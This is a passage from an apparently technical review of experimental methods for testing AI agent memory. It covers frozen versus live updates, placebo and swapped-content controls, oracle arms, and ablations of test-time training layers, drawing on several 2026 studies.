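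The sequential agent's accepted updates all added skills for new families, filling 63 of the 243 places available across the 27 streams. A family came back 17 times after the agent had already stored a skill for it, but the gate never accepted a replacement. The experiment is therefore evidence that adding skills for new kinds of task helps, but it provides little evidence about revising old ones. A looser gate accepted 287 updates and scored higher (0.884). At least 44 of those updates must have replaced an earlier skill, since there were only 243 places. But the looser gate also filled more of the empty places, so the revisions may not explain the higher score.

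A rerun with another model, GPT-OSS-120B, scored 0.914 with family-specific skills and 0.909 for Static. The agent accepted only two skills across all 27 streams, so turning updates off could hardly have changed the score. Across the experiment's four arms, 417 of the 972 editing requests produced no usable skill, mostly because the model reached its output limit. The similar scores are therefore weak evidence that updates don't matter for a stronger model. Experimenters should always report how many updates the live arm made.

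### What the extra calls contribute

The Frozen-compute arm, which makes the live agent's extra calls but never installs a skill, scored 0.775, the same as Static to three decimals.

This finding is weaker than it may seem, because the Frozen-compute arm's score had to match Static's unless something leaked from the update step into the repairs. The arm never changes its skill, so it gets exactly the same prompts as Static on the hidden programs. The researchers also ran the model at temperature 0, where it picks the most likely next word each time, and reused stored responses to identical requests. The arm is a good check for leaks, and the result rules out that making the calls alone raises the score.

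The same computation might have helped if the agent had spent it on the repairs. A test could give the arm without memory the same budget for second attempts or for checking its answers. None of the seven arms in the main experiment includes this control. The distinction between memory and extra computation matters less here, where the calls happen out of the agent's sight, than when their output reaches the agent during the task. In the study by Wu and colleagues, advice from a second model helped even when that model had no memory bank.

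Some indirect evidence suggests that computation doesn't explain the gains. The table compares four of the agents with family-specific skills on the 27 streams. The call counts include stored responses. A harmful update is one that lowered the next hidden score.

| How the agent accepts updates | Model calls | Score on the final test bank | Harmful updates |
|---|---|---|---|
| Strict gate after every round | 22,113 | 0.862 | 0 of 63 |
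| Looser gate after every round | 21,945 | 0.953 | 11 of 287 |
| Accepts every well-formed proposal | 5,265 | 0.940 | 24 of 321 |
| Writes all skills at the end | 28,512 | 0.820 | 0 of 34 |

The agent with the most calls did worst, and the one with the fewest came second. The strict agent used most of its calls to test its proposals, which protected it from bad updates but also led it to reject many good ones.

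### Gaps that grow with time

In *SPECMEM*, Song, Zhao and colleagues (2026) study a memory that affects only speed. Language models write one token (a word or part of a word) at a time, which is slow. In speculative decoding, a source that needs less computation guesses the next stretch of text, and the model checks the whole guess at once and keeps everything up to the first mistake. The output is the same as it would be without the guesses, so all that matters is how much of each guess the model can keep.

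The guesses here come from a store of past tool calls. A user who asked for Google's share price yesterday may ask for Apple's today, and yesterday's call is correct up to the company name. The measure is the mean number of accepted tokens per guess, which doesn't show whether the agent solves its tasks. The advantage for this kind of experiment is that the memory can't change what the agent does, so every arm gets the same sequence of calls and there is no feedback loop to separate from the effect of the update rule.

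Song and colleagues simulated 40 users with 15 tasks each. In a warm-up session, each user issued eight of the tasks once. The other seven first appeared at various points in the next 11 sessions, while earlier tasks recurred with different numbers. The frozen store kept only the calls from the warm-up, while the live store added each call once the model had confirmed it. Over the 11 sessions, the live store averaged 19.96 accepted tokens, compared with 15.70 for the frozen store and 5.92 for guesses made without memory.

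In session 1 the two stores were almost tied at about 21 tokens, because the warm-up calls were still recent and covered most of what users were asking for. The frozen store then fell to between 13.5 and 14.9 tokens, while the live store stayed between 18.9 and 21.5. By the last session the live store was 46% ahead. An experimenter who stopped after session 1 would have missed the benefit of updating, which appeared only in later sessions.

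The live store's own curve hardly rises at all over the 11 sessions, because the updates were preventing a decline.

The average advantage over all 11 sessions was 27%, and a shorter or longer test would have given a different figure. Cheng and colleagues' agent shows the same pattern, with a lead over Static that averaged 0.055 and was 0.107 at the last checkpoint. A gap that grows linearly from zero averages half its final value, however long the run. An average gain of, say, five points therefore depends partly on when the experimenter stopped the test. A plot of the gap over time, or at least separate figures for the first and last parts of the run, avoids this problem.

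The live store also differed from the frozen one in two other ways, since it kept a separate memory for each user and deleted old entries. To see which difference mattered, Song and colleagues tested a live store that all users shared, as they shared the frozen one. It averaged 20.06 tokens against 15.66 for the frozen store in the same set of runs. Separate memories then lowered the figure by 0.15 and deletion by 0.05, so the updates account for essentially the whole gain. (The researchers still recommend separate memories, for privacy.)

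The 46% gap may differ for real users. Song and colleagues do not claim that real requests drift as their simulated ones do. They chose how often new tasks would appear, and the gap shrank to about 2% when the warm-up covered every task. In simulated customer-service conversations, the live store led by 27% for airline and retail requests, where most calls were unique, but by only 11% for telecom requests, where most calls came from one shared diagnostic routine.

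### When a snapshot is enough

A test of a different kind of update found no benefit from continuing. The method in *Adaptive Memory Index Evolution for Agents* (Hu, Su and colleagues, 2026) leaves stored text alone and changes how easily a search finds it. In its simplest version, the system counts how often the search has returned each memory and lowers that memory's later scores. With n as the count, the adjusted score is

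new score = old score × (1 − 0.5 × n/(n + 3))

A memory that the search has returned three times loses a quarter of its score, and no memory can lose more than half. The penalty is meant to keep memories that turn up for almost every question from crowding out more useful ones, but it can also push down a memory that turns up often because people keep needing it.

Hu and colleagues tried this on questions about ten long conversations. They let the counts build up over some or all of the first three quarters of the questions, froze them, and measured recall on the last quarter. Recall is the share of the relevant passages that appear among the ten results. In another arm, they kept updating the counts through the last quarter.

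| Questions seen before the freeze | Recall on the last 386 questions |
|---|---|
| 0 | 65.67% |
| 59 | 66.97% |
| 288 | 68.39% |
| 576 | 68.01% |
| 1,154 | 68.91% |
| 1,154, with updates continuing | 68.91% |

The last two rows agree exactly, although the continuing updates changed the list of ten results for 306 of the 386 questions. For all but four questions, the new list held as much of the relevant evidence as the old one, and the four changes cancelled out, so overall recall stayed the same. Counting how often the lists changed would have wrongly suggested that the updates affected overall recall.

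The design is a good model for choosing a snapshot, because every freeze point faces the same later questions. A few dozen questions were enough for a measurable gain. But the result is for recall, and Hu and colleagues did not test in this comparison whether the agent's answers stayed equally good. The result also comes from memory stores whose content never changed. The questions in the last quarter concerned the same ten conversations as before, and the frozen counts already covered most of the interfering memories. In Song and colleagues' experiment, by contrast, almost half of each user's tasks first appeared after the freeze.

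In the paper's main tables, "Frozen" refers to an untrained language model that chooses which memories to penalise. The penalties keep accumulating, so that column is a live arm in the sense used here, despite its label.

### Reading a frozen memory

Some experiments test a frozen memory but have no condition in which the memory keeps updating. In *Externalise the Memory* (2026), Tu studies a simulated robot arm that must bring its gripper within five centimetres of a cube. A vision-language model acting as a teacher wrote a lesson after each attempt. At the start of the next attempt, it retrieved lessons from similar situations, along with their camera images. Tu then trained several adapters, which are small sets of additional weights, on the teacher's recorded attempts and tested them with and without a frozen copy of the teacher's lessons.

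With one of the adapters, the model reached the cube in 15 of 100 attempts without the lessons and in 49 with them. The weights were identical, so the difference must come from what the model read. This large effect supports the claim that reading the lessons helps, but no arm of the experiment continued to write lessons, so it can't show whether further updates would have added anything. The teacher kept writing lessons and had a similar success rate of 49.3%, but its attempts had other starting positions, and Tu treats the figure only as a rough reference level.

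Unusually for this field, Tu pre-registered the study, recording the hypotheses and tests before the results existed. This protects against choosing the most favorable comparison afterwards, so it matters which comparisons the registration covered.

- The comparison on identical weights, 15 against 49, was exploratory.
- The registered comparison set the same 49 against 26 for a model with another adapter, trained on text that included summaries of the lessons. The difference of 23 points was significant, but the two arms differed in their weights as well as in their access to lessons.
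- In October 2026, after seeing these results, Tu registered further tests before running them. As predicted, the lessons raised the success of the other three adapters to between 45 and 55 in 100 (from 25 to 53, from 26 to 53 and from 19 to 55). Another prediction failed. Tu expected the original model without any adapter to do worse than 49 with the lessons, and it scored 48.

In follow-up tests, the same buffer at least doubled success with three other sets of weights, which makes the exploratory result much more believable. On a harder reaching task, success rose only six points, from 14 to 20 in 100, and the interval for the gain (−4.5 to 16.4 points) includes zero. Tu suspects, as an exploratory reading, that the buffer held too few successful attempts at that task.

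The lessons also made the model write more and take longer at each step. In a small measurement of 20 steps per arm, it wrote 220 tokens per step with the lessons and 186 without, and took 13.7 seconds instead of 11.2. An 18% increase in written tokens seems unlikely to have caused a threefold rise in success. Still, no arm received irrelevant lessons and images of the same length. That control belongs with the tests of how an agent uses the content of its memory.

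### Choosing the snapshot, the length and the budget

A snapshot should come from the live run, as in the five-arm example, so that any later gap between the two comes from what happened after the copy. Tu computed a hash (a short code derived from the files' contents) of the frozen lessons before and after each run, and compared the two to confirm that nothing had written to the files. This check takes almost no effort and detects a frozen arm that is still learning.

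When to take the snapshot depends on the company's decision. If the company plans to stop the updates after a month, the experimenter should take the snapshot at the end of that month. If it has no such plan, the experimenter can test several snapshots on the same later tickets to see where the benefit levels off. The experimenter should fix the dates in advance, because otherwise it is easy to pick a snapshot that happened to follow a run of bad notes.

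A rough calculation helps with the length of the run. Suppose the notes written after the snapshot are relevant to a share r of the test tasks, and having such a note raises the chance of success on those tasks by d. Continued updating then adds about r × d. If a relevant note is worth 40 points and only 5% of tickets have one that the snapshot lacks, the expected gap is two points, which a small test will probably miss. If the share rises to 30% after several product changes, the gap is 12 points. (The formula leaves out any harm that new notes do to other tasks, as the boundary skill did.)

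The run must be long enough for new kinds of problem to appear and then recur, because a note about a new problem can't help until the problem returns. The number of tasks is a poor guide to whether a run is long enough. For example, 200 tickets that span a product redesign would test the updates better than 1,000 tickets about problems the agent already knew at the snapshot.

Matching the arms' computation is hard because an agent uses tokens both to write notes and to read them. Suppose the support agent makes 12 model calls per ticket, with three 150-token notes in each prompt. Reading the notes then takes 5,400 tokens per ticket. Writing a new one takes another call, which reads a transcript of perhaps 6,000 tokens and produces 150. A sham update on an agent without notes matches the 6,150 tokens for writing but none of the 5,400 for reading. A snapshot arm that drafts new notes and discards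 them nearly matches both, if it retrieves as many notes as the live arm and they are about as long. Cheng and colleagues padded every skill to 360 characters so that longer advice didn't make the prompt longer.

It is better to give each arm the same limits on calls and tokens, and the same rule for when to stop, than to force every arm to use the same number of calls. Good notes may let the agent close a ticket in 9 calls instead of 12, which is one of the benefits the company wants from a memory. The calls and tokens each arm used can then be reported alongside its success rate. If the live agent succeeds more often but also uses more calls or tokens, an extra arm without memory but with a larger allowance for retries can test whether the additional usage explains the difference.

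The figures should cover all the work the memory requires. When Song and colleagues timed their live store, they included its searches and writes, which each took about nine milliseconds per request. Bills can understate the work. In the accounts for Cheng and colleagues' follow-up experiments, the agent with the strict gate is listed at $0.00 because all its responses came from a cache of earlier runs, although it had logged 22,113 calls and 13.6 million input tokens.

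## Testing whether the agent uses what its memory says

Tu's study of stored lessons for a simulated robot did not include irrelevant lessons of the same length. The model may have done better because it followed the advice, or because any text in that place would have helped. For example, a heading that announces experience from similar tasks might make a model more careful, and a longer prompt might lead it to write longer answers. Oh and colleagues found that even a constant vector, which carries no information, can help a system that reads vectors instead of text.

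Tests that change the memory's content, such as placebos and swaps, separate these explanations. Blocking access to the memory does not separate them, because it also changes any computation that depends on the access. *Beyond Success Rate* (2026) makes this point in tests of models that control robots.

### How much of the benefit survives

Tiwari, Bhalla and colleagues offer a simple measure in *Does Video Memory Use What It Retrieves?*. They call the gain from the correct memory the benefit, and the share of it that a substitute preserves the recovery. With S for the score:

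benefit = S(correct) − S(no content)

recovery = (S(substitute) − S(no content)) / (S(correct) − S(no content))

In the five-arm example, the support agent solved 52% of tickets when it drafted notes but read none, 54% when it read irrelevant notes, and 60% when it read its own. Irrelevant notes therefore provided 25% of the benefit, or (54 − 52)/(60 − 52). The other 75% depends on something the irrelevant notes lack.

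Recovery is meaningful only when the benefit is reasonably large. If the agent's own notes had scored 53%, a placebo score of 52% would mean no recovery, and a score of 54% would mean 200% recovery. Tiwari and colleagues report recovery only where the correct memory helps.

The result also depends on the baseline. In the audit of news citations, *From Benchmarks to Behaviors* reports that a memory of Democratic identity shifted citations to the left compared with the houseplant memory, but the comparison with no memory was inconclusive. The houseplant arm cited slightly fewer left-leaning outlets and slightly more right-leaning ones than the arm without memory. Both differences could easily be chance, but they make the Democratic arm's gap from the houseplant arm larger than its gap from the arm without memory.

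### Raw attempts and condensed notes

The broadest test of this kind on text memory is in *Large Language Model Agents Are Not Always Faithful Self-Evolvers*, by Zhao, Wang and colleagues. They distinguish raw experience, which is the step-by-step record of an earlier attempt, from condensed experience, which is the advice a model distils from such records. They call an agent "faithful" to its experience if changing the experience changes what the agent does.

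The tests covered four agents. ExpeL collects attempts and advice in a training phase and then keeps both fixed. Dynamic Cheatsheet updates its memory after every task. G-Memory does the same for a team of agents, and its raw experience consists of attempts its designers curated in advance and attempts the team made. ReasoningBank also updates as it goes, but gives the model only condensed notes.

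The researchers removed each kind of experience altogether, emptied its slot, or filled the slot with irrelevant material. For raw experience, this material was attempts at unrelated tasks. They shuffled only the raw attempts, because condensed notes have no fixed order. For the notes, they used the punctuation placebo, which they call "filler", and "corrupt", which damages parts of each note.

Changes to raw experience had the largest effects. On ALFWorld, a set of household tasks in a text-based simulation, G-Memory with the model Qwen3-235B succeeded on 78.4% of tasks. Its success rate fell to 47.8% when irrelevant attempts replaced the curated ones, but only to 77.6% when filler replaced the condensed notes. A newer model, GPT-5.2, fell from 75.4% to 47.0% when the researchers shuffled the team's own attempts, while changes to the condensed notes had small and inconsistent effects.

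The pattern held in larger models. Zhao and colleagues ran ExpeL with six versions of Qwen3, from 1.7 to 32 billion parameters. The larger versions solved more tasks, but they were still much less sensitive to changes in the condensed notes than to changes in the raw attempts. In ExpeL the model writes its own condensed notes, so the larger versions presumably had better ones.

On some tasks, neither kind of experience seemed to matter. The table shows ExpeL's correct answers out of 100 on two sets of questions that require combining several facts.

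| Model and questions | Intact memory | Raw attempts changed | Condensed notes changed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-32B, 2WikiMultiHopQA | 62 | 63 to 65 | 63 to 65 |
| Qwen3-32B, Musique | 48 | 43 to 47 | 44 to 47 |
| Qwen3-14B, 2WikiMultiHopQA | 60 | 55 to 60 | 56 to 60 |
| Qwen3-14B, Musique | 37 | 41 to 42 | 34 to 44 |

Zhao and colleagues think the models already know enough to answer such questions, so experience adds little. If they are right, which is plausible, the memory provides little benefit that an intervention could remove, and we can't tell from the table whether these models would use their notes on a task where they needed them.

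### Filler characters in ReasoningBank

ExpeL responds only weakly to changes in its notes, but the model may still be using them. The notes and the raw examples come from the same pool of attempts, so a model that loses the notes may still find the information in the examples. This can't happen in ReasoningBank, which shows the model no raw attempts.

Zhao and colleagues tested this on WebArena, where an agent carries out instructions on working copies of websites. Before each task, a search adds the three most relevant notes to the prompt, each with a title, a one-sentence description and up to five sentences of advice. When the researchers removed the notes, Gemini 2.5 Flash's success rate fell in all four groups of tasks (shopping, content management, a discussion forum and maps). When they kept the notes section of the prompt but filled it with punctuation, the success rate barely fell.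 Irrelevant and corrupted notes also did little harm, and the agent sometimes did slightly better with altered notes than with the real ones. Two Qwen3 models and Gemini 3 Pro were similarly insensitive to these changes.

If these results hold, nearly all of the benefit survives without the content. The researchers suggest that it may come from the presence of a block of text or from the style of the section. Their arms form a series that could locate the source: no section, heading alone, heading with punctuation, heading with unrelated statements, heading with real notes. A gain at the first step would come from the heading and the instruction it carries. In that case the designers could delete the whole machinery of writing and searching and keep one fixed sentence in the prompt, which would be easy to test. (Whether the gain from the notes itself holds up is a separate matter, which a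 re-evaluation of ReasoningBank addresses in the section on how many runs to make.)

The filler arm is the strongest evidence here because punctuation contains no advice. The corrupt arm is much weaker evidence. In the example that Zhao and colleagues print, the intervention replaces a few words in each note with error tags and leaves the rest legible. One note's advice, to look up an exact name to avoid confusing two people, is still readable in the damaged version. Elsewhere they describe heavier damage, such as reversing causal relations. But when the damage is as light as in the printed example, we would expect an agent that reads and uses its notes to score the same.

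The printed "irrelevant" raw attempt starts with a question about where Clara Novello's father was born, continues with searches for two mathematicians, and ends with the answer "yes". A model that imitates this will do badly, so some of the drop under irrelevant attempts may come from following a bad example. That is still an effect of content, but it differs from the effect of losing a good example. Raw attempts also show how to write a valid action, so emptying them can remove information about format as well as anything they teach about the task.

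### What an unchanged score can hide

Zhao and colleagues define faithfulness by behaviour, but they mostly measure success. Their own examples show that an agent can fail because it used its notes. In one shopping task, a customer asks how much money to expect back from a cancelled order. Without notes, the agent opens the order page and correctly answers $365.42. With notes, it recalls advice not to open the details when the total is already visible, so it skips the page and reports $2,126.32, an amount for a different order.

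Such cases were not rare. The researchers collected tasks that the agent solved without notes but failed with them, and sorted the failures into three causes. For Gemini 2.5 Flash on shopping tasks, 45.2% of these failures came from distraction from the goal, 32.3% from relying on wrong assumptions and 22.6% from jumping to conclusions. Those percentages require at least 31 tasks. If both results come from the same runs, the agent must also have solved at least 32 other tasks with notes that it failed without them, because the notes raised its overall success on shopping. The outcome would then have differed on at least 63 of 187 tasks.

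Some of those differences would have occurred anyway, since an agent that samples its words at random will not solve exactly the same tasks twice. Running the intact agent a second time and counting the tasks whose outcome changes would show how many. Without that count, the differences on the 63 tasks can't be attributed to the notes, but the small change in the average isn't evidence that the notes had no effect either.

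If an agent's notes lead it to pass 30 tasks it would otherwise fail and to fail 30 it would otherwise pass, replacing the notes with filler reverses both effects and leaves the score unchanged. That result would show that the content has no net value, but not that the agent ignores it. This affects what to do next, because better notes would help only an agent that uses them.

Measuring behaviour directly avoids some of this. *What Does Context Compression Cost an Agent?* (2026) describes a control that replaced part of an agent's digest, a summary of the current state, with invented information of the same format and length. The agent took the same number of execution steps but made between 3 and 23 more retrievals in each of the 20 runs. It also retrieved 18% more than an agent with no digest. This analysis was done after the fact, and the agent may have been reacting to contradictions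 in the invented text. Still, a count of completed tasks could have missed the effect.

The experimenter can also insert advice that would visibly change what the agent does. *The Compliance Trap* (2026) compares helpful memories with plausible but wrong ones, and with memories from another task on the same website. It tests whether the memory changes the agent's action, whether the change persists as the agent sees more of the page, and whether the agent recovers if the change is harmful. For the support agent, the experimenter could insert a note recommending a particular wrong setting and count how often the agent tries it. This would show that an agent reads its notes even if it gains so little from them that replacing them with filler barely changes its results.

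Noise can also hide small effects. With 134 ALFWorld tasks, the difference between 78.4% and 77.6% is one task. If we treat the two arms as independent samples, the 95% margin of error on that difference is about ten points either way. Comparing the arms task by task could narrow the margin, but that requires the individual outcomes. The drop to 47.8% is far outside the margin, while the filler result is compatible with either no effect or a loss of several points.

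The researchers don't always describe these differences even-handedly. They called it a large degradation when G-Memory lost 6.8 points after they emptied the team's own attempts. ExpeL with Claude Sonnet 4.6 scored 53 on 100 questions with intact condensed notes and between 47 and 56 after changes to them, and they called those results close to the original. ExpeL's largest drop, six points, is nearly as big as G-Memory's, and either could be chance. I would trust the contrast between raw and condensed experience where the effect of raw experience is around 30 points, but I would consider it unproven that condensed content does almost nothing.

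ఀ

Zhao and colleagues also used gradients to estimate how much each part of the prompt influenced the output. Condensed notes scored low throughout, and the record of the current attempt dominated in the later layers. But they measured this just before the agent's final action, when a note may already have shaped the attempt. In the refund example, the note kept the agent from opening a page, and a measurement at the last step would attribute much of that effect to the current attempt.

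### When any typical memory will do

The video audit finds systems in which the specific memory contributes almost nothing, and it does more to explain why. It mainly studies DINO-WM, a model that predicts vectors describing what a camera will see next. Tiwari and colleagues kept the model's weights fixed and trained a small add-on that stores earlier views and feeds them back when the camera returns to a place. They then measured the distance between the predicted vector and the one from the earlier visit.

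On Ego-Exo4D, a collection of videos of people performing skilled activities, this error fell from 0.851 without memory to 0.456 with the correct memory. A valid memory from another scene gave 93% of that reduction. The average of the memories seen in training, which contains nothing about the test scene, gave 102%, which is within sampling error of the full reduction. In two other datasets, the training average gave 101% of the reduction on 7-Scenes and 70% on TUM. The TUM figure is very uncertain, with an interval of 59% to 94%, because the test had only two recordings.

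The researchers' best explanation is "representation repair", in which the memory nudges the model's internal description of the scene towards a form that the rest of the model handles well, and any typical memory can do this. This explanation makes two testable predictions. A substitute should work less well the less it resembles the memories seen in training, and its direction should matter even if its length stays the same.

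Both predictions held on Ego-Exo4D. As the researchers moved an average memory away from those seen in training, recovery fell steadily from 102% to 1%. When they kept the vector's length fixed and rotated it in four steps, recovery fell from 101% to 29%, then to 2% and 0%. So injecting an arbitrary vector doesn't produce the benefit. A random or blank substitute is therefore a poor test of whether a system uses specific content. Random vectors recovered almost nothing here, and that result alone would have suggested that the model needed the right memory, even though an average memory recovered the full benefit.

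Two other systems behaved differently. WorldMem generates video of Minecraft and has a built-in memory of past frames. A memory of the wrong place from the same journey recovered 94.1% of the benefit, but one from a different journey in a different landscape recovered only 43.7%. The model seems to depend on the general surroundings much more than the exact spot. These percentages may be too high, because WorldMem can't run without memory and the baseline is therefore a memory full of zeros. If the zeros themselves harm the output, part of the measured recovery is just the absence of that harm.

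SAM 2, which follows an object through a video, depends heavily on having the right content in its memory. On a scale where 1 is perfect, its tracking score fell from 0.926 to 0.182 when Tiwari and colleagues gave it the spatial memory of another object. Replacing the spatial memory with zeros gave a score of 0.173, so the wrong memory provided about 1% of the benefit of the right one. The test covered only ten videos, and in two of them the current frame was enough to track the object. When an object had disappeared and come back, the score fell from 0.459 to zero.

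The difference makes sense because a model can predict a familiar kind of scene fairly well from the current view, but a model that has to pick out a particular object after an absence needs information about which object it was.

### Erasing one technique

Text memory can carry information the model can't get any other way. In *Is this machine playing?*, Cloos, Norelli and colleagues (2026) left 13 copies of a coding agent on a simulated island for 30 hours each, with a body and some text files but no assigned goal. The agents climbed, stacked blocks and experimented, and wrote down what they found. The researchers then gave them four goals, with an hour for each.

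One goal was to build as many five-block towers as possible. The island starts with 12 blocks, enough for two towers, but throwing a rock hard enough produces more. The researchers erased every mention of this technique from one agent's files and compared the edited agent with an intact copy. The average number of towers fell from six to two. Scores on the other three goals did not change significantly.

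Those three goals make the experiment convincing. If the editing had generally damaged the files, or if the agent simply did better with more text, the other scores should have fallen too. An effect that appears only where the erased information is needed is hard to explain unless the agent uses that information.

The evidence that the other goals were unchanged is weaker than the evidence for the drop. Each comparison uses only five runs per version. With so few runs, a two-sided Mann–Whitney test, which compares ranks, reaches significance only if one version wins at least 23 of the 25 possible pairings, so it would probably have missed a modest effect on the other goals. The researchers also chose three particular agents for these edits, so the results show what written notes can do, but not how often they do it.

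The other two edits show that what an agent's memory says can help or hurt its results. One agent had falsely written that placing blocks was an unreliable way to stack them and that throwing was better. Erasing this raised its score for the tallest tower. Another had discovered that throwing a block in mid-jump sends it much higher. Without that note, it took 19 minutes instead of 60 seconds to get a block onto the island's highest point, but it did better at getting many objects up there, probably because it went back to the slower, more reliable method of carrying them. An average over the two goals could have hidden both effects.

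The saved files in *Coding Agent Memory Post-training* also seem to help because of their content. Blanking the files lowered the agent's success, and replacing them with files from another task recovered only about 18% of the loss. The largest drop came in a shopping environment that deletes the conversation between purchases, so the agent relies on the files to remember what the customer wanted. Rock-throwing and customer requirements are specific facts that the model couldn't have learned in training, but much of ReasoningBank's advice is general, and a capable model may follow it without being told.

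### Missing knowledge and missing ability

When a memory makes no difference, the notes may lack the necessary facts, or the model may be unable to use them. Jiang, Navet and colleagues (2026) distinguish these explanations in *Magnolia*, a paper on a computational chemistry agent of the same name that keeps lessons from earlier projects. Using two language models, they replayed four tasks under three conditions: with memory off, with memory on, and with the decisive facts pasted straight into the prompt, which they call the oracle arm.

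| Task | Memory off | Memory on | Facts in the prompt |
|---|---|---|---|
| Setting up a docking calculation (10 checks) | 1, 4, 4, 4 | 10 in all four runs | 10 in all four runs |
| Recalling a protocol for covalent docking (13 items) | 0, 1, 1, 1, 1 | 12, 12, 13, 13 | 13 in all four runs |
| Following the project's conventions | 0 of 4 runs passed | 4 of 4 | 4 of 4 |
| Choosing which part of a molecule may move | 1 of 8 runs passed | 5 of 5 | 5 of 5 |

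The models passed everything in the oracle arm, so they were able to do the work once they had the facts. If they had failed there, the task would have been too hard for them, and a poor score with memory would not have been evidence against the memory. If models pass in the oracle arm and fail in the memory arm, the fault lies in writing, storing or finding the notes. An oracle arm for ReasoningBank, with notes by someone who knows the websites well, would show whether the model can benefit from advice in that format at all.

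Jiang and colleagues took the answer keys from the memory store itself, which makes the high scores with memory less surprising. The test measures whether the agent finds and applies what the project recorded, and it doesn't establish that the resulting chemistry is better. The memory-off arm also lacked the standing rules and the handover from earlier sessions, and no arm had irrelevant notes. The researchers describe the replays as case studies.

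The agent's mistakes are better evidence that it used the memory's content. An early version of the store contained an outdated setting for covalent docking, and the agent reproduced it until someone corrected the entry. Runs with memory still missed only one item, a fixed random seed, which was also absent from the store. A longer prompt or an encouraging heading could not produce those particular errors.

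### Writing good notes and benefiting from them

An agent that gains nothing from its updates may write poor notes or make poor use of them. In *Harness Updating Is Not Harness Benefit*, Lin, Wu and colleagues (2026) vary the model in each role separately. One model solves the tasks, and another reads the records and updates the "harness", which is the first model's skills, prompts and memories. They used seven models and three benchmarks, covering software repair, tool use and skill-based tasks.

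The choice of writer made little difference. With the task-solving models held fixed, the average gains from the best and worst writers differed by at most 3.1 points on any benchmark. On the skill-based tasks, the smallest writer, Qwen3.5-9B, produced a gain of 3.8 points, and the much stronger Claude Opus 4.6 produced 2.3.

The choice of reader mattered far more. On software repair, Qwen3-235B gained at most 19.3 points and Opus 4.6 at most 2.6, but Opus 4.6 already solved 74.2% of the tasks without updates. To see why some models gained little, Lin and colleagues measured how often each one loaded a skill on the skill-based tasks and how often it followed the skill after loading it. They used another language model to judge whether the skill was followed.

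| Model solving the tasks | Loaded a skill | Followed it once loaded | Success before updates | Best gain, in points |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-32B | 25% | 14% | 0.0% | 5.8 |
| GPT-OSS-120B | 45% | 44% | 0.0% | 7.0 |
| Qwen3-235B | 96% | 35% | 4.7% | 1.1 |
| Haiku 4.5 | 79% | 60% | 5.8% | 15.1 |
| Sonnet 4.6 | 96% | 73% | 24.4% | 3.5 |
| Opus 4.6 | 96% | 76% | 25.6% | 5.8 |

These rates correspond to the reading and using stages of an update channel. Qwen3-32B often failed at the reading stage, in one case because it put the request for a skill inside a longer command that the system did not recognise. Qwen3-235B nearly always loaded a skill but then usually deviated from it. The models also followed skills less closely as a task went on. Qwen3-32B's average adherence score, on a scale from 0 to 1, fell from 0.52 just after loading to 0.13 at the end, while Opus 4.6's fell only from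 0.89 to 0.80.

Lin and colleagues conclude that weak models benefit least, mid-strength models most, and strong models somewhat less because they have less room to improve. Their figures only partly support this. Qwen3-32B, the weakest model, had the smallest gain on just one of the three benchmarks, and on the skill-based tasks it gained 5.8 points, the same as Opus 4.6. The scores on those tasks are consistent with a set of 86, so 5.8 points is five tasks. The "best gain" is the highest of three results with different writers, which tends to overstate the benefit when the results are noisy.

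The design doesn't fully separate reading from writing either. Each set of updates was based on the attempts of the model that later used it, so when that model was weak, the updates were written from worse material. A small gain could reflect those worse attempts as well as poor reading. Giving every model the same frozen set of skills and testing them all on the same new tasks would remove that difference.

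## Switching off weight updates at test time or retraining without them

The support agent's language model finished training before any of the notes existed, so removing the notes returns it to its original condition. Weight updates can rarely be removed so cleanly, because designers usually train the whole network with the updates running, and the other weights come to depend on them. An experimenter can turn the updates off in the finished network or train a new network without them, and the two experiments can give very different results.

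### One step of test-time training

Test-time training methods keep changing some of a model's weights while it processes an input. Researchers first used test-time training to adapt a trained model to inputs unlike its training data. It has since become a type of network layer that can replace attention. Attention keeps a key and a value for every earlier token, so its memory use grows with the length of the text. A test-time training layer compresses the keys and values into a fixed number of fast weights, W.

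For each token, the layer goes through four steps:

1. It multiplies the token's vector by three learned matrices to get a key k, a value v and a query q.
2. It feeds the key into a small network f_W, and an inner loss L measures how badly the output f_W(k) matches v.
3. It takes a gradient step on the fast weights, W′ = W − η∇L(f_W(k), v).
4. It feeds the query into the updated network and passes the result, f_W′(q), on to the rest of the model.

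*Fast Spatial Memory with Elastic Test-Time Training* (2026) calls the third step "update" and the fourth "apply". Many implementations take one gradient step for a whole chunk of tokens, which is faster.

The simplest inner network is a single matrix, so that f_W(k) = Wk. With the dot-product loss, −v·(Wk), the gradient step is

W′ = W + η v kᵀ

This is the outer-product rule from Schmidhuber's design, with a step size added. With the squared error, ½‖Wk − v‖², it becomes

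W′ = W + η v kᵀ − η (Wk) kᵀ

The extra term subtracts part of what the memory currently returns for that key, which gives the delta rule. *DeltaTTT* (2026) derives two existing designs as special cases of test-time training with a matrix memory. The delta rule gives DeltaNet, and a plain sum of the terms v kᵀ gives linear attention.

Suppose a layer with a step size of 0.5 and a key of length 1 stores the value 10 and then the value 20 under the same key. With the additive rule, the memory returns 5 after the first write and 15 after the second. With the delta rule, it returns 5 and then 12.5. If the layer writes 20 twice more, the delta rule gives 16.25 and then 18.1, approaching 20, while the additive rule gives 25 and then 35.

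Ordinary training sets everything else, including the three matrices and the starting value of W. *Universal Test-Time Training* (2026) describes this as an outer loop around the inner one. During training, the gradient of the loss on the real task, such as predicting the next word, passes back through the fast-weight updates to the slow weights, so the network learns to store information in the fast weights that it can use later. After training, the slow weights stay fixed and only the inner loop runs. The fast weights return to their learned starting value before each new sequence.

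A falling inner loss, like a growing file of notes, is weak evidence that the updates matter, because the inner loss doesn't measure how well the model does its actual task. *In-Place Test-Time Training* (2026) points out that the target v usually comes from the current token, and that learning to reproduce it is not guaranteed to help predict the next token.

### Two ways to remove the updates

Write S(a, b) for the score of a model trained in condition a and tested in condition b, where each is "on" or "off" for the updates. Then

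inference-time ablation = S(on, on) − S(on, off)

retrained ablation = S(on, on) − S(off, off)

The inference-time ablation tests whether a trained model relies on its updates, while the retrained ablation tests whether a system can do as well without them. For example, a model might score 70% with its updates and 40% with them frozen, and a new model trained without updates might score 68%. Freezing the updates lowers the score by 30 points, but removing them before training lowers it by only two. The network regains the other 28 points by training under the same condition in which it is tested.

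The two results together are more informative than either alone.

| | A model retrained without updates is about as good | A model retrained without updates is much worse |
|---|---|---|
| Freezing at test time does little harm | The updates do little on these tasks | The updates help during training and are dispensable afterwards |
| Freezing at test time does great harm | This model relies on its updates, but another could do without them | The updates do work that the rest of the design cannot take over |

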